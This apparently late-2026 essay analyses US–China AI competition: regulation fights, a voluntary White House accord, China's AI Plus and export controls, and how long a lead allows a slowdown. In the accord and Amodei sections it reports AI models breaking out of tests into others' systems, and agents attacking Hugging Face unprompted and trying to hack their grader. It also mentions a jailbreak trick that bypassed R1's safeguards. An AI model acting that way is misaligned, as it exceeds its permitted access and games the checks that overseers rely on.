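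In a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the Chinese government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that use around the world. In his view, the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. By this reasoning, American delay would make nobody safer, because the technology would arrive anyway and a government with less respect for individual freedom would decide how people use it.

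OpenAI made a similar case in its comments on the Action Plan, where it contrasted AI "built on democratic principles" with the authoritarian kind built under the Chinese Communist Party. Some people who want stricter rules than Andreessen does also accept the premise, so it is more than a slogan for opponents of regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. If coming second would be that harmful, these people are right to count it as a drawback of caution.

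### The charge that the argument serves the industry

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that AI companies benefit from portraying AI development as a race with China. By its count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums). It has raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that it says would help China.

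Military suppliers had a more direct interest. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir, a data analysis company whose chief executive also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Companies were citing competition with China well before today's models existed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

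A self-interested argument can still be correct, and Transformer itself discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million. More importantly, companies draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic says that competition with China is a reason to restrict chip sales, while the chip company Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Believing in a race therefore does little by itself to determine which policies a company supports. Those seem to depend largely on what the company sells and how soon it expects AGI.

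### The order Trump refused to sign

The best evidence that fear of China changed a decision comes from May 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared to be good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about it. White House staff then prepared an order for the government to examine frontier models before release, with their developers' cooperation.

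Trump was due to sign the AI order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told journalists he disliked parts of the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he wanted nothing to get in the way of that. *Politico* and other media reported that Sacks had telephoned Trump to warn that the order would hurt America in the race, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The call surprised White House staff, who thought Sacks supported the order.

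On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order without a ceremony. It allows the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. PPC Land (2026) points out that this closely resembles the mandatory scheme Trump abolished 17 months earlier.

Trump's cancellation fits the claim that rivalry works against restraint, because he held back a limit his own staff had prepared and gave the lead over China as the reason. But the effect was small. The delay lasted 12 days. The 30-day period was shorter than some in the industry expected, but O'Brien notes that it was unclear how much the two texts differed. Fear of China does not explain why the scheme is voluntary, since the May version was voluntary too. In June, the White House cited free speech and innovation as its reasons for not overseeing all new models.

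The administration also continued its work on model reviews after the next Chinese success, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July. In early August, the White House was still discussing its testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. If Chinese progress were the main influence on policy, that would have been an obvious time to drop the reviews.

### September 2026: Congress and the Treasury say no

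Calls to slow down became much louder in September. Senator Bernie Sanders asked for an immediate pause in AI development. On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei then published a proposal for pacing, and Altman called for changes in how companies and governments handle the technology.

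In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He went further in September, saying that if China were to pull away on AI, "nothing else would matter".

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took the same position. On 13 September he urged Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he gave his reason, saying that a moratorium would mean "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

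In the same remarks, however, Johnson said that companies should slow down if they wanted to. Bessent agreed, saying in an interview that AI companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). This is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because if all the leading American companies slowed by six months, China would catch up by the same amount whether Congress had ordered the delay or the companies had chosen it. Johnson and Bessent might argue that companies could speed up again faster than Congress could repeal a law. Even so, they seem to object at least as much to government compulsion as to the loss of speed.

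Bessent was also concerned about liability. He suspected the companies of asking the government to take responsibility for AI so that they could avoid paying for any harm, which he said would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He wanted to keep pressure on the companies to be careful, for reasons unrelated to China.

Neither man opposed every safeguard. Johnson supported independent auditors and more transparency, though he rejected an international agency to regulate AI. Bessent's testimony to Congress on 15 September shows how the race encourages wider release of models. He accused Chinese firms of distilling closed American models and called for more open American ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). An open-weight model is hard to restrict once people have downloaded it, so competing this way makes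 later restraint harder.

Chinese commentators saw little difference between the two American camps. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says in the state-run *Global Times* that officials want to preserve American dominance and that companies call for a slowdown to stop rivals from catching up (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). He predicts that "no company will actually slow down."

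### The Accord on Super Intelligence

Johnson also said in mid-September that he and Trump were summoning the heads of the big AI companies to the White House. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord's title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use that name the same day.

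The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from hacking into other systems.
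2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a model breaks out of a test and reaches another company's computers, as several did in 2026. The controls should detect the breakout, and the internal team should find out why they didn't prevent it. The outside auditor should test the repair, and the board committee should hear about all of this from people whose jobs don't depend on the engineers. These four layers are a sensible way to catch carelessness, but they neither set a level of capability at which a company must stop training nor limit how fast it may proceed.

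The accord's measures also lack any means of enforcement. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering doing so.

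Sacks argued that the accord was better than waiting for an international agreement. This is persuasive for audits, which take up little of a company's time. The United States loses almost nothing by starting them alone, and it does not need to check what China is doing. The argument is weaker for limits on the speed of development, which could cause America to lose its lead and for which an agreement with China would matter most. A government can also require audits at home while it negotiates an agreement abroad.

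### What the public wants

The US government wants AI to develop quickly, but most Americans think it is developing too fast. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said that AI was developing too slowly.

Officials who favour speed are therefore not just following public demand. Still, someone can think AI is moving too fast and also want the United States to stay ahead of China, and an answer about speed alone doesn't show which they would give up. People may also have an opinion about AI without voting on it, while a super PAC with $100 million focuses almost entirely on it. Public unease has had some effect, though. After the signing, Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy.

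### When rivalry produces more control

Fear of China has also led Washington to impose limits. The largest are the export controls on chips, which would have no purpose without the rivalry. The Action Plan has chapters on enforcing those controls more strictly, building high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, and assessing the national security risks of frontier models. In the plan, the White House also proposed collecting intelligence on foreign frontier projects and testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

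Most of these measures restrict who can obtain AI or the chips behind it. They do not slow the American companies that build it, and some help those companies by holding back competitors. The pre-release reviews come closer to restraint, because they can delay a model's public release by up to a month. But their immediate cause was the danger that Mythos, an American model, posed to banks and infrastructure. Even without a foreign rival, the government would have reason to worry about criminals using such a model.

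Treating AI as a matter of national security can also increase government control over it while reducing public scrutiny. The administration put the director of the National Security Agency, which runs electronic espionage, in charge of deciding which models need review, and it kept the testing framework private. Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear Washington could be quietly choosing which companies get a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants to move the work to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

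### Would American companies hurry anyway?

American AI companies have strong reasons to move fast besides competition with China. Their closest competitors are one another, so a company that paused for three months would lose customers to another American company long before it lost them to a Chinese one. Investors who have paid for data centres also want a return. In the economic models described earlier, competing firms race even with no foreign country involved.

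Commercial rivalry explains the companies' behaviour better than the government's. If Congress made every American developer slow down, Chinese companies would be the main competitors not bound by the rule. The argument about competition with China is therefore strongest against a binding limit on the whole industry, which is what Johnson was rejecting.

It is hard to separate fear of China from dislike of regulation, because the same officials hold both views and both lead to the same policy. A lasting American lead would help to distinguish them. Officials who resist limits mainly because of China should become more willing to accept them as the lead grows, while those who dislike regulation in general should not. The lead widened in the autumn, and Washington had imposed no binding limit on the pace of development by early December, but a few weeks is too short for a fair test.

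## Is China running the same race?

American officials who say their country must not slow down usually assume that China is trying to reach the same goal first. Many China specialists doubt this. They think Beijing wants cheap AI that runs on Chinese chips and spreads through factories, hospitals and government offices, and that it has little interest in reaching superintelligence first. Others argue that Chinese laboratories are trying to build the most advanced AI with state support, and that only a shortage of chips holds them back.

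The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a developer without enough compute behaves much like one that doesn't care about the frontier. Both build efficient models and compete on price. The most useful evidence is therefore what Chinese officials and companies did when they had a choice.

### What Beijing has asked for

The main policy is AI Plus, which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued in August 2025. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists six areas for it, including industry, science and government. The policy's targets measure use rather than capability. AI agents and "intelligent terminals", meaning devices with AI built in, should reach a penetration rate of over 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the plan gives no guidance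 on how to measure penetration, which makes these targets less firm. By 2035, China hopes to have a fully intelligent economy and society, according to IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law*. A companion policy on manufacturing, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, promotes the use of three to five general-purpose models in factories, along with specialised models for every branch of industry.

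Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. In Chan's view, they see AI much as they saw the internet, as a general tool that makes many industries more productive. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan called them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Robots matter a great deal to this strategy. The latest Five-Year Plan makes them a priority, and the Chinese company Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

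Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government is racing too. In 2017 it set a goal of leading the world in AI innovation, which it could not meet just by installing other people's inventions. R. David Edelman, a former technology adviser to Barack Obama, said on the same podcast that the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China". He sees it in the United States mainly as a way to justify policies after the fact.

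### Does adoption matter more than the frontier?

Some Western analysts think Beijing has chosen the better strategy. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that a country gains more by using good models everywhere than by owning the best one. It draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose book on technology and great powers holds that wide deployment usually benefits a country more than ever-smaller improvements in performance. A factory that inspects parts with a camera, for example, needs a reliable, cheap model and may gain nothing from one that can also prove theorems.

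Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead in deployment. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, has 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction, and runs DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals. Public opinion also helps. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

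The evidence for a Chinese lead is weaker than the general argument. Robots and automated ports show that China is good at automation, but much of that automation has little to do with the models at issue in the race. Klaassen and McDonald report that only 40 percent of American and European firms use AI in their work, but they give no matching figure for China. The general argument also depends on the best model being only slightly better than the next. British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed that the difference is already large in cyberattack. If recursive self-improvement widened such gaps, having the best models could matter more than being good at automation.

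### Money and chips

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, which is about nine times as much per company per year. The gap could mean that Chinese companies aren't trying to develop AI as fast as possible, or that they can't buy enough chips or raise enough money to spend more. Chan's testimony cites shortages of both chips and money.

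The same shortage helps explain why Chinese laboratories are good at making AI efficient. They rely heavily on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and on quantization, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory. American companies also use these methods but have less need for them.

A better test came when Washington relaxed its controls on one of Nvidia's stronger chips, the H200. Chinese laboratories could have used as many as they could get, but according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two, and thought the first to build it would win everything, would probably have let the chips in. The decision is strong evidence that Beijing puts self-reliance ahead of short-term speed. It is weaker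 evidence about the longer term, because a government that feared another American ban might see a domestic chip industry as the surest way to reach the frontier.

China is hurrying to build that industry. Chan compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent before 2023. The main obstacle is manufacturing. The Dutch company ASML cannot sell China its most advanced machines for printing circuits, so Chinese chipmakers print the finest patterns in several passes on older ones, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Even so, they hope to increase output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two.

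### What the laboratories want

Chinese companies can have different aims from their government. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI in China. Their views matter because developers around the world build on both companies' models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have also wanted their own versions of Claude Mythos since Anthropic showed what it could do.

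Some employees describe their work as a race they would rather not be in. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, expects AI to match him at the job within six months to a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which Liu explains why he carries on. If he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, he writes, other companies would develop theirs anyway and his career would end in the same way. He concludes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". This is prisoner's dilemma reasoning, and it does not depend on what the State Council wants.

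The two accounts of China therefore partly describe different people. Officials set targets for adoption, while several of the best laboratories aim for the frontier and benefit from the state's work on chips and electricity. For an American worried about being overtaken, the laboratories matter more in the short run, though the government could give them far more money if it decided the frontier was worth it.

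### Why give the models away?

China's open-weight releases fit a strategy of adoption. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A company that gives away a model can later sell cloud services and support to its users. Edelman said that some American companies feel uneasy about Chinese models but use them because they cost about 5 percent as much. Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*).

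A state that hoped to use superintelligence to dominate others would have little reason to let companies publish their best work. But openness also suits a company that is behind, since few customers would pay the leader's prices for a weaker model, and the company may become less open once it catches up. In the month of Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

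### Military use

There is little public evidence about how the Chinese military uses AI. Chan says only that military and security agencies have long wanted it for both defence and attack. In draft export rules of October 2026, officials proposed banning exports of high-performance agents built for defence, so they evidently expect such agents to exist. Neither fact shows that the armed forces are waiting for superintelligence. Cyberattack is the clearest military reason for Beijing to care about frontier AI, because a government that wants AI in every power station and hospital has more to lose if a rival's model can break into them.

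### Do China's own rules slow frontier work?

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some respects. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national content rules, and the more influential services have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. More recent rules require labels on AI-generated material. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court will hold providers of AI software liable for harm only if they are at fault, but that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. The court will apply a stricter standard to robots.

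Beijing kept these rules in place during the rivalry, so competition does not rule out every kind of restraint. But most of them limit what a model may say to the public or decide who pays when it does harm. The 2023 rules do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, so a laboratory can train a far more capable system without asking anyone's permission. Hajdari adds that pre-release reviews do not cover changes a company makes afterwards.

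Hajdari also cites observers who say that many Chinese laboratories lack the compute for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. If that is right, the American chip controls that slow Chinese developers down also make it harder for them to spare chips for safety work.

It is uncertain whether Beijing could stop a dangerous model before its developer published the weights. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast from July 2026, considers whether the government might leave companies alone, restrict a powerful model to chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or nationalise the work. The rules on content would not determine which of these happens, because a model can answer political questions as the rules require and still be very good at breaking into computers.

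Chinese safety policy is easy to misread in translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and CSET's translators choose between them case by case. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies have signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and some Western researchers see this as a sign that the two countries' concerns are converging. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, calls this an "imagined convergence".

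### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, which suggests that AI is a priority (商务部, 2026). The AI technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control.

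荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the thresholds for models. A company would need permission to export a model's core technology if the model met any one of these conditions:

- It took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to compute, the same figure that Biden's executive order used for its reporting rule.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

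Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the limit on parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is not over the limit, but 荣 counts it among the top ten. Whether it qualified as a top-ten model would depend on which ranking officials used, since Artificial Analysis had no Chinese model in its top ten in early December. The draft would ban some exports entirely, including models trained on the most sensitive national data, and tools that write and modify malicious code.

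The draft export restrictions have wide exemptions. They leave out technology that is already public, which would exempt the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max but not the closed ERNIE 5.0. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that a company wanting to publish a restricted model would get an automatic licence, more or less on application.

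The case of Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China, seems to have made the rules more urgent. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks and blocked the sale in April 2026. Manus gave up the deal in August.

The thresholds suggest that Beijing cares about the frontier, because they single out the largest and most capable models for protection. But the exemptions protect the low-cost foreign business that a strategy of adoption needs. Like the American chip controls, the draft restricts who can have the technology. It does not limit how fast Chinese companies can develop it. It could even encourage riskier releases, because a company can avoid most of the paperwork by publishing its model's weights, which it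 cannot take back.

### How China received the slowdown debate

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington in July 2026 to help pace the industry. Hajdari found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. The Chinese response became hostile after Amodei published his proposal for pacing on 12 September. The state-backed *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said at a press conference that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI.

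Other commentators in the *Global Times* shared Ma Jihua's view that both American camps wanted to contain China. Qi also quotes Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade, who thinks talk of runaway AI gives companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that have not produced an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, says Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

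Amodei's essay gave this argument some support. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan was for America to slow down a little while China slowed down a lot. But the same measures make sense for someone who sincerely fears AI and wants enough of a lead to be careful with it. The argument that both camps are the same also leaves out a real difference, since a binding American limit would cost American companies money and slow their work whatever it did to China.

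Zhang thinks that Chinese analysts underestimate how much of the American debate is sincere and look for the real motive in balance sheets and opinion polls. At a conference in Seoul, a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years was baffled to hear that Amodei supports export controls simply because he wants democracies to hold the most powerful technology. Chinese engineers have reacted more angrily. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and many readers agreed with his post. The "saviour premium" from Tan's model appears on both sides. Amodei and Liu each fear what the other's country or company would do with the technology, and each has concluded that his own side must not fall behind.

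Others rejected a slowdown on practical grounds. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that Chinese laboratories cannot yet see the risks that American ones report, and should therefore build faster, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*. Huawei sells the chips those laboratories would use. If Xu is right that the dangers become visible only near the frontier, a follower will have little reason for caution until it has almost caught up. On 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount." Gao wanted regulators to make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

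Chinese officials do consider the risk of losing control of AI. The commerce ministry said the draft export controls would help keep AI under human control, and called for countries to address the risk of losing that control together. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to include existential risks under *anquan*. But the concern may not be strong. Klaassen and McDonald cite a survey in which students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among existential risks, behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Officials who mention the danger have mostly called for safeguards and cooperation alongside rapid development, whereas Amodei calls for slower development.

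### What follows if the aims differ

If Beijing is not trying to reach superintelligence first, some of the American hurry rests on a mistaken belief. That belief may also have become partly true, as can happen in a security dilemma. By Chan's account, the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 pushed Chinese leaders to prioritise self-sufficiency in chips, and the domestic chip industry will eventually supply the compute for larger models. Correcting the mistake might not change much in Washington, though, if Edelman is right that officials there often use the race to justify what they already wanted to do.

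A follower also limits how far the leader can slow down, even if the follower isn't trying to race. A six-month American pause could close most of the gap between the two countries. Even if the Chinese government cared only about factories, it would then have models about as good at cyberattack as the American ones, and its aims could change faster than the United States could respond. Klaassen and McDonald think China could build the world's largest data centres more quickly and cheaply than the United States, so American planners have to consider what Beijing could do as well as what it now intends.

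Different aims could make a joint limit easier to agree on, because a country that mainly wants cheap, useful AI would give up little by accepting a cap on the largest training runs. They could also make it harder, because in most of the models in which states hold back, they do so for fear of a disaster, and officials who see AI as a better version of the internet fear one less. An American proposal to slow down would offer these officials protection from a danger they consider remote, but they would have to give up economic growth they are counting on.

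## Can the United States slow down without losing its lead?

A country that is ahead in AI can slow down for a time and still be ahead. People who want slower development call this "spending the lead on safety". The leader gives up part of its advantage and uses the time to test its models, guard them against theft and study how they go wrong. Mike Johnson and Scott Bessent, who fear that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States, are right that a lead can run out, though how soon it would do so can partly be calculated.

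### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, meaning that the best Chinese models match the best American ones of eight months ago. If American developers slow to half speed and Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month, and China catches up in 16 months. If American developers slow only to 80 percent of their old speed, the lead lasts 40 months. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − s) months, where s is the leader's speed as a share of its old speed.

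The gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't provide more time for safety. American developers would make eight months' worth of progress in 16 months at half speed, or 32 months' worth in 40 months at 80 percent speed, so either way they would end up eight months behind their old schedule. A complete halt would also provide eight months. The leader can choose when to use that time but can use it only once.

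This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would advance just as fast with less American work to copy. As tilmanr and Schaeffer argued, the gap that matters is the one that would exist if American companies slowed, and a follower that depends on copying would slow too. Suppose half the follower's speed comes from copying, and that half is proportional to the leader's speed. If the leader slows to half speed, the follower slows to 75 percent of its original speed, and the lead lasts 32 months.

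| Leader's speed | Lead lasts, if the follower keeps its pace | Lead lasts, if half the follower's pace comes from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 8 months | 16 months |
| 50 percent | 16 months | 32 months |
| 80 percent | 40 months | 80 months |

With this much copying, an eight-month lead allows 16 months of delay. A follower that could only copy would never catch up. It might keep its old pace for a while by copying models the leader had already released, which would narrow the gap, but then it would have to slow down too.

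Copying also weakens the argument for going faster. If the leader speeds up by half, an independent follower falls an extra half month behind each month, but one that gets half its speed from copying falls only an extra quarter month behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, makes this point about China in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. If a rival is good at following, he argues, the leader can't answer every advance by going faster, because the rival will then follow at the new pace.

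Nobody knows what share of Chinese progress depends on American work, and the example also assumes that both sides move at a steady pace. If recursive self-improvement begins, each month could bring more progress than the last, so even a short lag could become a greater disadvantage.

American companies would also have to slow down together to make use of the country's lead over China. Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, so if Anthropic alone dropped to half speed, OpenAI would pass it long before a Chinese company did.

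### What Amodei proposed in September

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

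The other was a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when many of them attacked the site without being asked to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in August that about 700 agents had taken part. By Amodei's account, some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less serious incidents.

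Both of these reasons concern what was happening inside American companies. China comes into the essay as a limit on how far they can respond. The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
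2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little about such dangers by studying them. He believes an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

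Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead. In the passage on China quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

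There is some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is evidence about misuse, and much weaker evidence about whether a more advanced Chinese system would escape its makers' control.

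The military claim needs more support than Amodei gives it. Bauschard points out that a country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers to build and use drones. Cyberattacks are an exception, because an attacker can use a better model without building much else. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as a weapon that China can control. The accusation is partly unfair, because Amodei raises the control problem for Chinese projects too.

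A larger difficulty is that the lead seems too short for the plan. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept its pace, the lead would give the United States only that much time, but Amodei wants a year or two. The United States would need a longer lead, a slowdown by China in response to its own, or an agreement with Beijing.

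### Who should set the pace?

Amodei's competitors backed him within hours, according to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Elon Musk, who heads xAI and had not joined the industry's earlier calls to slow down, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that afternoon, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

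*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI tools. The week before, the company had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. But OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier models in November. The releases show how little the chief executives' agreement changed without a rule that bound them all. They don't prove the executives were insincere, since each had said only that the industry should slow down, and neither could expect the other to wait. Mok accepts that the concern about safety was real, but says the companies also had large financial and political interests at stake.

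Donald Trump replied to Amodei's essay by declaring that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees and sees two ways to win, by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that the rest of the world builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. He argues that China already leads in open models, since people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. A system of inspectors and pre-release tests would suit companies that can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which nobody can do with published weights. This is a real drawback, but Leavy blames the plan for a weakness that already existed, because the leading American companies already keep their best models closed.

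In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says, but objects to a leading AI company deciding how fast everyone should develop the technology. In his view, all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which already carries out the tests and audits it wants the government to require. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

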